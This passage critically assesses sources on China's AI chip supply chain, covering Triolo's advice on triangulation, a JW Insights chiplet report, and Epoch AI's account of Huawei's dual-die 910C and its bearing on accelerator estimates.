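Triolo recommends "triangulation", or checking several sources against each other, because few good, unbiased sources understand the whole supply chain. This is sensible, but Triolo leaves some of the most authoritative sources unnamed, so readers can't repeat the check. Triangulation also works only if the sources are independent. Someone who found the figure of 45,000 wafers in both SemiAnalysis and Tom's Hardware would have only one source.

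Li's *JW Insights releases report on Chiplet industry chain* summarised the company's research on chiplets, smaller dies that a manufacturer combines in one package. It said that leading international companies had commercialised the technology on a small scale, while Chinese companies were "still working on the sector". The article is dated 17 May without a year, but is probably from between 2021 and 2023, when the English edition is known to have been running.

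Li's report may have been right when it was published, but Epoch AI's description of the 910C shows that the claim doesn't hold for China today. The 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, had two logic dies in one package, and Huawei was selling it in large numbers. An analyst who relied on Li's report in 2025 would have assumed one die per 910C and estimated twice as many accelerators as the same wafers could yield.

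In a teardown cited by Epoch AI, the Huawei 910C had logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so Huawei could sell a multi-die accelerator before China could make all of its parts. That evidence fits quite well with JW Insights' view that chiplets needed the whole industry to develop together. The site's call for policy support is harder to assess because its clients stand to benefit.
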